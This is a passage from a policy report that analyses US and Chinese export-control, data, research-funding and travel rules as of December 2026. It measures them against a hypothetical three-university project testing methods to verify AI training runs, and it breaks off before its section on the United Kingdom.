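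The bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Someone in Beijing could therefore rent time on a chip in Malaysia, even if shipping that chip to Beijing would have required a licence. The user could run programs on the machine but could not download controlled software or receive controlled technology.

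The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know the data centre will supply a significant volume of compute to an entity headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An owner who later starts supplying such customers also needs a licence. The bureau decides applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.

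Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, while a university experiment on a toy model needs a handful.

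The November rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Singaporean university has no such exemption, so it could more easily rent time in a US-owned data centre in Singapore than buy the same chips for its own campus.

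The rule is in force but could still change, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier remote access are open to dispute.

### Model weights

The United States also briefly had an export control specific to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models, excluding openly released weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including 4E091.

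No entry on the Commerce Control List now specifically covers model weights. A company's secret weights could still be subject to the EAR as US-origin software or technology, and a transfer to an organisation on the Entity List might then need a licence. For other recipients, the developer's commercial interest in secrecy is probably a stronger barrier than export law. This change to the list favours joint verification research, since checkpoints contain weights, but it helps least with the models a treaty would cover.

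### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions take most academic knowledge out of the EAR. One covers published information, which anyone may share with anyone. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, this includes a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to foreign coauthors, provided the researcher intends it to become public if a journal or conference accepts it. A researcher can therefore send a draft to coauthors in Beijing before submitting it to a journal.

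The other is the fundamental research exclusion. It originated in National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was building up its armed forces with US technology, and some had proposed controls on university science. The directive instead set the policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The government was to classify the results of federally funded research if national security required controlling them. This left little room for research that was unclassified but still restricted.

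The EAR follow the directive's definition closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists normally publish and share widely. Research does not qualify if the researchers have agreed to limits meant to protect commercial secrets or national security. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

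The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not necessarily the information used to produce them. If a chip manufacturer gives a US university confidential documentation to build a monitoring device for verification research, the exclusion covers the device's published design but not the documentation. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* also notes that the exclusion applies only to technical data and software. A prototype circuit board is a physical good, so the university must classify it like any other export, even if it has published the design.

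A company that sponsors research may review a paper before publication, without affecting the exclusion, to remove confidential information it supplied or, if the delay is temporary, to protect its patents. If the contract lets the company block publication for other reasons, the results lose the exclusion until that restriction expires.

Results that researchers choose to restrict become subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), if they are of a kind the regulations cover. For example, partners who discover a security flaw in a chip may responsibly decide to keep it secret while the manufacturer prepares a fix. Sharing the details with the foreign partner during that time could then need a licence, especially if the partner is on the Entity List. Partners ought to agree before testing how they will handle flaws, and that agreement is partly a question for an export lawyer.

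Encryption software under entry 5D002 can remain subject to the EAR even after publication, unless it meets conditions in a separate section of the regulations. A verification tool almost always contains cryptography, though often of a less sensitive kind. The entry mainly covers cryptography that keeps data confidential, so a module that encrypts a training transcript for transport might fall under it. Hashes and digital signatures, which show only that nobody has altered a record, would probably not bring a program under the entry.

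The exclusion for fundamental research is narrower for weapons technology. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations limit it to research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, according to the University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*. These rules do not cover most AI verification work, but they might cover a project that borrowed sensors or tamper-proof seals from a weapons programme.

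### Personal data

A separate law, the Justice Department's Bulk Data Rule, covers data about people. It prevents China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela from obtaining large quantities of sensitive personal data from the United States, such as health and genomic records. The restrictions also cover data related to the US government. Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) describes how the University of California, Los Angeles introduced a review process in October 2026 to comply with the rule and with a National Institutes of Health policy on biological samples. More than a dozen other universities have taken similar steps.

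The fundamental research exclusion is part of the EAR, so it does not by itself lift this restriction. A verification project can usually avoid the problem by using data such as power readings and chip logs, which contain no health information. But to repeat part of a training run, the verifier needs the training data. If the model was trained on US hospital records, sending those records to a Chinese verifier could be unlawful even if the model and the code could be shared legally. An audit that uses records of real users' conversations with a chatbot could raise the same problem.

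### The example project, step by step

The table gives the likely answer for each step of the three universities' test under US export law, as of 6 December 2026. It assumes that no sponsor restricts publication.

| Step | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a test at a meeting in Singapore | No | The partners discuss published or publishable knowledge |
| Send draft papers and unpublished code to the Chinese university | No, if the partners intend to publish both | Fundamental research, with a check for encryption |
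| Share the toy model's checkpoints | No, if the partners intend to publish them | Fundamental research, and no entry covers model weights |
| Share a chip manufacturer's confidential documentation | Probably, for an advanced chip | It is an input to the research |
| Ship an advanced US chip to China | Yes | The exclusion does not cover goods |
| Supply advanced US chips to the Singaporean university | Yes | New requirement of 19 November 2026 |
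| Let the Chinese university use a few chips in Singapore remotely | Probably not | Far below the compute threshold |

The core of the project needs no licence, even if the Chinese university is on the Entity List. The partners can write the software, train the model and exchange the records. They can also measure how far genuine results differ between the two kinds of chip, because each university can recompute the segments on machines it already has and send back only the numbers. China's own export controls determine what the Chinese university may send out.

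Partners need licences when they want to move hardware or learn how it works internally. This affects verification methods that rely on devices in and around the chips much more than checks of training records. The easiest project to carry out is therefore the one that raises the fewest security concerns, which is roughly what legislators would want from export controls.

The answer would be different at a larger scale. Suppose the test succeeds and the partners want a neutral data centre in Singapore to repeat segments of a large Chinese training run, using a few thousand advanced US chips. The chips would need a licence to enter Singapore unless a US-owned company operated the centre. Repeating a Chinese developer's training would arguably also count as supplying compute "to or for" that developer, and the volume would exceed the threshold. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems,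 such as those that choose products for online shoppers, but this would not help a verifier. The US government could grant a licence, and presumably would under a treaty. Without a treaty, researchers would still have to ask for permission to build the facility, even though such a facility might persuade governments to sign one.

### Whether a ban on collaboration would end the exclusion

The proposed White House rule would bar the use of federal grant money for work with many countries, which could indirectly affect export control. Stand Up for Science, a US advocacy group, argues that such restrictions would "disqualify" federally funded research from the fundamental research exclusion, Zhang reports. The group warns that a vast amount of research could then face new restrictions that the rule's drafters did not intend, and that the Commerce and State Departments would have many more licence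 applications to process.

The argument has some basis in the regulations. Fundamental research is research for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for national security reasons, and a grant condition that excludes Chinese partners looks like such a restriction. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that they lose the fundamental research exclusion if they agree to limit who may join the team by citizenship. The EAR list restrictions on the participation of non-US citizens "or other categories of persons" as an example of specific national security controls.

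But those examples come from a note that mostly supports the opposite conclusion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the results of government-funded research under such controls still qualify as fundamental research if the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish without restriction. A grant holder who left out the barred partners and published as usual would meet both conditions. The proposed ban also concerns spending on foreign collaborations, not excluding Chinese citizens who work at US universities. So the claim that the rule would disqualify funded research in general does not hold under the current EAR.

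The predicted consequences also seem too broad. Research that lost the exclusion would become subject to the EAR, but much of it would fall into the residual class EAR99 and still need no licence for most recipients. Work with partners on the Entity List would be affected most, but the grant rule would already have prevented much of it.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A researcher who broke the collaboration ban would not have satisfied the control, so breaching the grant condition might also result in an unlicensed export. Universities may act before this is settled. Cole Donovan of Stand Up for Science expects them to take "a much more precautionary approach" to foreign collaboration in general, and a compliance office that uses a checklist like Berkeley Lab's could well treat the exclusion as lost. The Commerce Department could prevent this by confirming in writing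 that the note applies to the new grant conditions.

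## Conditions on US federal research money

Most of the example project needs no export licence, but if the US university pays for its share with a federal grant, it must also meet the funder's conditions. Five years ago those conditions mainly required disclosure, and a researcher who reported a Chinese partner could usually continue the collaboration. The Pentagon now forbids joint work with listed organisations in the research it funds. NSF and the White House have also proposed bans.

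### Disclosure and risk review

NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum issued in January 2021, directed agencies to protect government-funded research from foreign interference and exploitation. Guidance issued a year later relied largely on disclosure. Researchers had to report any foreign or domestic funding or in-kind support, such as free computer time, according to AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). By February 2026, six large funders, including NSF and the Pentagon, had adopted a common form for these reports.

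The guidance also required universities with more than $50 million a year in federal research money to set up research security programmes. These cover cybersecurity, foreign travel and training in export controls. Five years after the memorandum, agencies had still not implemented the requirement that universities certify their programmes.

Congress wrote part of this policy into law in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which is the source of the certification on malign foreign talent recruitment programmes. Broadly, these are schemes in which a foreign government rewards a researcher for improper acts such as handing over confidential results. Congress was trying to stop hidden or exploitative ties while protecting open ones, and AAU notes that the act also says the resulting policies should not prohibit international collaboration.

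In June 2023 the Pentagon began reviewing the risks of fundamental research before funding it. Its reviewers use a decision matrix, a table that sets out how to respond to each kind of foreign tie. The matrix covers talent programmes, foreign funding, foreign patent applications and affiliations with certain foreign organisations (Hogan Lovells, *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, 2026). It called for mitigation of many of these ties, such as giving up a post abroad. In 2024 NSF announced its own case-by-case process, which it planned to try first on proposals in quantum research.

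Under the rules of mid-2024, the US university in the example project would have disclosed its Chinese partner, answered questions about the partner's military ties and perhaps accepted some safeguards. If the partner had been on a restricted-party list, approval would have been harder to get, but still possible.

### The Pentagon's bans

According to AAU, the Pentagon's Section 1286 list names universities and other academic bodies in China, Russia and elsewhere that the Pentagon believes have behaved maliciously or take orders from their country's armed forces or intelligence services. The list also names foreign talent programmes. The Pentagon published it alongside its 2023 policy and has since enlarged it.

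The Section 1260H list names Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. In *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, Hu (胡, 2026) points out that the list includes companies better known for consumer products, such as the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The annual defence acts have repeatedly changed who is on the lists and the consequences of being listed. For example, the act for fiscal 2025 widened the definition of a Chinese military company to include entities with research partnerships with Chinese institutions.

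In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited research awards to companies on the 1260H list. AAU reads the memo more broadly, as a ban on collaborating with listed companies or using their equipment. *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* also announced a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks of existing awards and work on automated vetting.

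The revised matrix of 9 March 2026 removed most of the doubt. It uses 13 federal lists, up from four the year before. According to Hogan Lovells, a university may not use Pentagon money to do fundamental research with any listed organisation or to use equipment from one. The equipment clause could affect verification research directly, because a method that has to work on both US and Chinese machines needs testing on Chinese chips, whose maker may be on a list.

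The matrix also applies to papers the Pentagon did not fund. If a key researcher on a proposal has published with someone at a listed organisation, the Pentagon requires mitigation before making the award. Hogan Lovells calls this "a real challenge" for universities, since some international coauthors contribute very little to a paper. A privately funded verification paper written with researchers at a listed university would be lawful, but it could therefore complicate its US authors' Pentagon applications for years. The Pentagon has relaxed its policy in one respect by having reviewers concentrate on the past five years instead of ten.

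Congress has gone further than the matrix, which forbids particular projects. The funding bar in the defence act for fiscal 2025 applies to universities that work with institutions on the Section 1286 list, and the fiscal 2026 act extended it, according to AAU. Read literally, the bar would put all of a university's Pentagon money at risk over one joint project, even if someone else paid for it. A university lawyer might argue that only the joint project loses its funding, but few universities would want to test that argument.

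The audits that the Pentagon ordered in 2026 made the broader reading more credible. The Pentagon told 30 universities to review all the collaborations it had identified with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations linked to rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-funded language centres. The universities had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, adopt strict mitigation plans that included ending problematic partnerships, and report by 31 August. Those that failed to comply would lose eligibility for future federal research funding, with no stated limit to the Pentagon's own grants.

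### The National Science Foundation's letter

NSF announced its planned ban in a letter to researchers on 8 July 2026, saying it was aligning its policy with the Pentagon's. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban. NSF supplies about a quarter of federal funding for basic research at US universities, according to Hu, so the change would affect many researchers who have never applied to the Pentagon.

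The ban would stop institutions from using NSF money to collaborate on research with a listed organisation or its employees. It would also stop "senior/key personnel" from collaborating with a listed organisation on research funded by their NSF award. This group generally includes anyone whom the grant proposal names as senior staff or whose résumé it contains, according to Steptoe (2026).

Senior staff would also have to give up any appointment at a listed organisation, and any research support from one, while the award lasts. This condition is wider than the others because it covers support for any project. Suppose a US professor has an NSF grant for unrelated work and joins the example project with private money. If the Chinese partner is listed and lets the professor use its chips for free, that could count as research support, since federal disclosure rules already cover in-kind contributions.

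An appendix to the letter identifies the lists that count, 12 in all according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. Some come from the Departments of War, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, and others from the customs service and the communications regulator. A funder that adopts all these lists also adopts every future addition, whatever the reason for it. Denis Simon, a former executive vice-chancellor of Duke Kunshan University in China, fears that members of Congress will press to add many more names, according to 华侨网's *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规，“几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作”* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting in *Science*.

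The ban seems narrower than *Science* suggested when it described it as covering "nearly all" Chinese research institutions, in a passage reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026). The lists contain several well-known universities, including Beihang University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Sichuan University and Sun Yat-sen University. But in July 2026 the Chinese medical news service 丁香园 did not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang University listed under their own names (*多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规*, 2026). These are among China's strongest universities in AI, so a verification project could still find a good partner. It would also need to check individual laboratories, because some lists name parts of universities.

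The university's authorised representative and the senior staff would certify compliance when they submit a proposal. The university would also have to find and deal with prohibited activities before it spends any NSF money. Steptoe notes that recklessness is enough for liability under the False Claims Act, so a university could not safely sign without checking. The firm advises universities to review applications centrally instead of letting faculty prepare them on their own.

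NSF did not define "collaboration" in the main text of the letter, although everything else depends on the term. Steptoe thinks it might include joint publications, visiting scholars, shared data and multi-institution projects, and perhaps even buying standard research tools from a listed company. Researchers have also asked whether a conversation at a conference would count. Kevin Wozniak of COGR, an association of research universities, told *Science* that coauthorship is not necessarily collaboration, 华侨网 reports. The protection for open conferences in NSF's revised draft helps with conversations but does not settle whether shared code or a jointly agreed test would count.

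The ban has not taken effect. NSF planned to introduce it on the same date as its new grant guidance, in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. In August, the University of Kentucky was still preparing staff for it (*Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, 2026), and on 4 December McKenzie still described the restrictions as a proposal. NSF has not made clear whether the ban would apply to existing awards. According to Steptoe, new conditions often apply only to new proposals and some continuations.

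### The proposed rule for all federal grants

The rule that OMB, the White House budget office, proposed in May 2026 would apply to federal grants in any field. It would forbid using federal money for a "collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered country or entity, as quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026). That wording is broad enough to include coordination as well as collaboration, because three universities that only agreed on what a successful test would look like, and then built their own versions separately, would still have an agreement.

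The ban in the OMB rule would cover any country that the US government has sanctioned, restricted on national security grounds, or formally labelled a foreign adversary or a "country of particular concern", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Covered entities include those that such a country owns or controls, those on federal lists of concern, and those affiliated with such a country's military or intelligence services. The ban would therefore cover China's public universities whether or not they are on a list. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, recently moved from Berkeley to Tsinghua. NSF's ban would still let US grant holders work with him there, but the OMB rule would not, as 华侨网 points out.

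The clause on national security restrictions might cover even US allies. Cole Donovan of Stand Up for Science told Zhang that it could include 17 European Union countries to which the Biden administration limited chip exports. By the same reasoning it could include Singapore, because advanced US chips have needed a licence to go there since November. OMB may well not intend this, but the Singaporean university is supposed to be the neutral verifier in the example project, so its US partner would want a written answer before spending any grant money.

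The Office of Management and Budget's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) is modeled on the Wolf Amendment, a spending provision cited in its preamble that has limited NASA's bilateral work with China since 2011. The rule would be stricter, extending the limits to every federal agency and to multilateral projects of any size. Stand Up for Science argues that a single Chinese researcher in a large consortium could then force federally funded Americans to leave it. In a physics experiment with a thousand partners, the others would be unlikely to withdraw with them. Adding neutral countries to a US-Chinese verification project to reassure both sides would not make it eligible for US money.

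An exception requires either a law authorising the activity or a finding by the head of the funding agency, or their designee, that it poses no risk to national security and is in the national interest. A verification project has a reasonable claim to be in the national interest, since the United States would need such tools to check on China. It would be harder to certify that the project poses no risk. Zhang reports that Donovan expects universities to ask for approval "only when absolutely necessary".

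The Office of Management and Budget states that researchers could still use other money to collaborate with covered partners. But the ban would apply to indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for shared expenses such as buildings and administration. A privately funded project that runs on a campus computing cluster may depend on staff and electricity that federal grants help pay for. The university would need to separate those costs, and it might decide that a small project is not worth the accounting.

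Political appointees would have a larger role in choosing all projects, including purely domestic ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), senior appointees would review each discretionary award before the agency issued it and check that, where applicable, it would "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Scientific reviewers would only advise. Under a separate "domestic-first" policy, an agency could award research money directly to a foreign university only if a law allowed it or a senior appointee found a compelling interest. The Singaporean university could still take part as a subrecipient of a US grant, unless Singapore counted as a covered country.

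An agency could also end a grant that no longer served the agency's priorities or the national interest at that time. Ropes & Gray notes that the agency would have to give only a brief reason and would not have to offer an appeal. It could suspend the grant for up to 90 days while deciding whether to end it. This is a particular problem for verification research, which takes years and depends on relations with China. A project that officials welcomed after a successful summit could lose its funding after a later dispute.

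Two smaller changes would affect the ordinary work of any joint project. Grants could pay for attending conferences only if the agency had expressly approved it in the award, and for journals' publication charges only if a law required it or the agency approved in advance. Under both changes, researchers could still publish, which they must be free to do to rely on the fundamental research exclusion from export controls. But the US group would need permission to use its grant to pay for attending a conference in Singapore where it planned to present the results.

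The rule is not in force. OMB wanted it to begin on 1 October 2026, but Congress blocked it in a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief. Section 157 of that law bars OMB from finalising the rule, or any substantially similar one, until 11 December. AIBS, a federation of biology organisations, warns in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that OMB would be free to finalise the rule after that date.

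Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026) described the decision as still open in mid-November. An undated campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, reports that none of the proposed funding bills would block the rule. If Congress passes a new spending law without such a provision, OMB could finalise the rule within weeks. The new terms would apply to new awards and to existing ones when an agency amends them, so the terms of a current grant could change before it ends.

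The block may not cover everything in the rule either. NSF has removed from its own draft the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal. But AIBS reports that other agencies are still writing parts of the rule into their policies, and it wants Congress to make clear that the block covers them too. Researchers therefore need to check their funding agency's terms, whatever happens on 11 December.

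### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have also proposed writing a ban into law. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act on 19 May 2026, and the House sent it to its science committee. A Senate bill with the same title would stop anyone from using a federal research award to "enter into, support, or carry out" a research collaboration with a listed organisation. Zhang describes the House bill more broadly, as a bar on working with listed organisations while holding a federal grant. Whether a grant holder could join the example project with private money would depend on this difference.

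Both are only bills. Congress left an earlier, broader proposal, the SAFE Research Act, out of the defence act for fiscal 2026. According to AIP, that bill would have denied federal grants to researchers and institutions with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities". A law would matter even if the agencies had already adopted similar bans, because a later administration could not undo it without Congress.

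### The security case

Supporters of the restrictions argue that US taxpayers should not help a rival's armed forces. The Section 1286 list is meant to identify institutions that work under military or intelligence direction, where scientists may be unable to refuse requests to help the military. The Department of War justified its audits by citing the risk of unauthorised technology transfer and intellectual property theft.

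In a September 2025 report, the House Select Committee identified more than 1,400 papers, published between June 2023 and June 2025, that had Pentagon support and coauthors at Chinese institutions. More than half involved organisations that the committee tied to China's defence research and industrial base. The committee put the value of the US funding behind the papers at over $2.5 billion. In a second report that December, it identified more than 4,300 papers with Department of Energy support and coauthors at Chinese institutions, about half of which involved defence-linked organisations.

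The committee relied on what the papers disclose, matching funding acknowledgements with the authors' employers. This shows that collaboration with defence-linked institutions was common and not confined to a few careless laboratories. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because a paper on plant genetics counts the same as one on missile guidance if the authors' employers are the same. The $2.5 billion is the value of the US awards, not the amount that went to China or the cost of the joint work.

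The count is limited evidence about whether the Pentagon's earlier policy worked. The period begins in the month when the Pentagon introduced its risk reviews, but the reviews apply to new proposals, and many papers published in 2023 and 2024 must have come from grants awarded before the reviews began. A fair test would count papers from grants that had passed a review.

A more convincing argument for using a list is that reviewers can't reliably assess the risk case by case. A programme officer in Virginia can't see what a laboratory in Harbin does with shared code, and a university that wants a grant has a reason to play down the risk. A list is cruder, but everyone can check it. NSF also expected that sharing an approach with the Pentagon would reduce paperwork.

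Open publication doesn't fully address these concerns. Anyone can read a finished paper, but a partner also learns which approaches failed and how the equipment behaves, and gets the results months earlier. In verification research, a partner with military ties might also learn how to defeat the verification method. This is a real risk for work on tamper-proof devices and chip security, but a much smaller one for work on a toy model trained on public text, where the partners intend to publish the code and records.

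### The universities' reply

Universities generally accept that foreign governments try to exploit US research. AAU lists the steps they have taken, including stricter rules on conflicts of interest, closer review of foreign partnerships and gifts, and more contact with the FBI. It asks Congress to take account of these measures before adding requirements that are "duplicative, unnecessary, or counterproductive". The list does not include evidence that the measures prevented any losses.

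Their main objection is that broad bans also stop work that benefits the United States. Peter Michelson, a Stanford University physicist who organised a faculty protest against Moolenaar's earlier bill, told *Science* that the policies of NSF and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would do American science only harm, 华侨网 reports. Research organisations also warned NSF that its proposal could complicate compliance and discourage useful partnerships, according to McKenzie. OMB compares its rule to existing restrictions and expects it to reduce risk, but does not estimate how much scientific work the ban would prevent. Neither side has estimated the overall gain or loss to the country.

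Hu objects on China's behalf that NSF is legally stretching lists that officials drew up for other purposes. This is right about the Entity List, which does not restrict joint fundamental research. It was already out of date for the 1260H list, which Hu describes as a limit on the military supply chain, because the Pentagon had applied that list to research funding six months earlier. In any case, a government can attach conditions to its grants that it does not impose on everyone. The better question is whether a list made to control trade is a good guide to dangerous research.

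The lists restrict research by partner, regardless of subject. They would block a federally funded test of training records at Beihang, even if every file were public, but allow a more sensitive project on chip security at an unlisted university. NSF's earlier approach could in principle distinguish between these two projects. A compromise would keep the ban for institutions under military direction but allow a named exception for verification research with published results. The OMB proposal contains a procedure that could be used for this exception, but an agency head would have to accept that a small risk is not the same as a danger to national security.

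### The example project under each rule

The effect on the three universities depends on who funds the work and whether the Chinese partner is on a list. The table assumes the partner is a Chinese public university and shows the position as of 6 December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Partner on a relevant list | Partner on no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules under NSPM-33 and the CHIPS Act | In force | Report the support and appointments | The same |
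| Pentagon matrix of March 2026 | In force | No joint work with Pentagon money; earlier joint papers need mitigation | Allowed after a risk review |
| Defence act limits tied to the Section 1286 list | In force | The university may put its Pentagon funding at risk | No effect |
| NSF ban | Proposed | No joint work with NSF money, and no posts at or support from the partner | Allowed |
| OMB grants rule | Proposed; Congress has blocked it until 11 December | No joint work with any federal grant, unless the agency makes an exception | The same |
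| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Bill | No joint work with federal research money | No effect |

The project can go ahead today with an NSF grant and an unlisted partner such as Tsinghua, and it could continue if NSF adopted its proposed ban. Of these measures, only the OMB rule would stop it. The project is also possible today with a partner on NSF's proposed lists, but NSF may object during its review, and a careful university would hesitate to begin three years of work that might become ineligible in the first year.

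The Pentagon is the least suitable funder, although it has an obvious interest in knowing whether an AI treaty could be verified. A university could not use Pentagon money for a project with a listed partner. Even with an unlisted partner, the university would have to check that none of the Chinese chips or network equipment in the test came from a listed company.

Private money avoids most of the bans but not all of their consequences. A foundation could pay the US group to work with a listed university, and the group could publish the results without violating the March matrix. The group would then have to explain the paper in any Pentagon application over the next five years. If the partner were on the Section 1286 list, the US university might have to defend the project in an audit. A professor who depends on private money for one small study may therefore need the consent of a compliance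 office whose main concern is protecting hundreds of other grants.

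## Research security rules outside the United States

US law governs only what the US university in the example project may do. The Chinese university must follow Chinese law when it sends its code and records abroad, and its researchers may need permission to leave the country. Britain, the European Union, Canada and Australia have also tightened their rules since 2020. They differ on whether to judge a project by its topic, its partner or the people who work on it.

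### What Chinese law controls

China lists most of the technology it controls in two lists of dual-use items and a catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or requires permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the catalogue into English as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The 23 prohibited technologies include silkworm breeding, traditional papermaking and rare earth refining. One entry that could matter for verification covers information security technology, including tools for detecting security threats, that involves state secrets and is used by Chinese government, finance, industry or research bodies. Monitoring equipment designed for a government data centre might qualify, though a program that records the training of a toy model is unlikely to.

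The restricted part of the catalogue is much longer and includes some AI technologies. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms and certain AI interfaces, such as speech recognition, to this part. Neither entry describes a method for checking training records.

According to the trade publication Metals Wire, an exporter of restricted technology needs a preliminary licence before it negotiates a contract and a formal licence after it signs. The contract has no legal effect until the formal licence is granted. Local commerce and science bureaus usually review the application first and can pass it up to the ministries. Academics tend to agree on a project with colleagues before asking the compliance office about it. If any part of the example project were restricted, the Chinese university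 could be in trouble for discussing terms too early.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 governs the country's control lists for dual-use items. Like the US deemed export rule, it can apply even when nothing crosses a border, because it covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreigners. A Chinese engineer who explains a controlled chip design to a visiting American may therefore need a licence.

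China's data rules are more favourable to research cooperation than their reputation suggests. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad any "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or the public interest if leaked. But rules issued in March 2024 exempt data produced in academic cooperation if it contains neither personal information nor important data. They also let an organisation assume its data is not important unless the authorities have told it otherwise or publicly classed that type of data as important. Chip logs from a toy model trained on public text should be easy to share. Power readings from a large commercial data centre are a harder case, since they reveal how much compute the site has.

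Secrecy law is the least predictable part of China's research security rules. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires people with access to state secrets to get approval before they travel abroad. It also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends to documents and data that concern "national security and interests". Chinese researchers have no list that shows whether the layout of a computing centre, for example, is a secret, as US researchers have the Entity List for checking organisations, and a mistake could lead to prosecution.

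A newer Chinese regulation on investment abroad took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Article 13 bars investors from using an overseas investment to move controlled technology or data out of China without approval. The article also covers indirect transfers. CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* lists three examples: sending technical staff abroad, giving guidance across borders and arranging training for people in other countries.

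The regulation applies to investors, so it probably doesn't cover three universities that exchange code. It could cover them if the Chinese partner set up a company in Singapore to own the software or run the test centre. Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) notes that the regulation also covers overseas investments by individuals resident in China and new types of cross-border technological collaboration. A professor who took shares in the Singapore company might therefore need approval as well.

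### Reported limits on travel and contact

The evidence that China restricts travel by AI researchers as a group comes from press reports, as China has not published any such rule. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad. Tom's Hardware adds that no official guidance defines who is covered. Chinese agencies reportedly chose people by their importance to the country's AI ambitions, and some of these engineers previously only had to report their trips.

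The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported milder guidance, with no formal ban. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had advised AI leaders to avoid the United States, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. They reportedly feared that travellers might disclose technical progress or be detained by the US government as bargaining chips.

These accounts are plausible, because China already restricts travel by people who hold state secrets and, according to Tom's Hardware, by senior researchers at public educational institutions. But anonymous sources can't show how many people need approval or how often officials refuse it. The older restrictions may affect the example project more than the new ones, since the Chinese partner is a university. Its professor might travel to a meeting in Singapore without difficulty or have the trip cancelled a week beforehand.

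Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to engage directly "have become increasingly limited". Xiao does not blame either government for this. Xiao wants scientists to be able to join technical talks without fearing that this will make their later travel or exchanges more difficult.

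Some Chinese scholars would accept narrower cooperation in return for clearer rules. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Zhao Minghao and Chen Yutong of Fudan University recommend fewer areas of collaboration, with well-defined boundaries between security and development. Verification of toy models would be a reasonable candidate for one of these areas. The proposal would require Beijing to publish boundaries too, and much of what a Chinese researcher may not discuss currently depends on an official's judgement.

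### The United Kingdom

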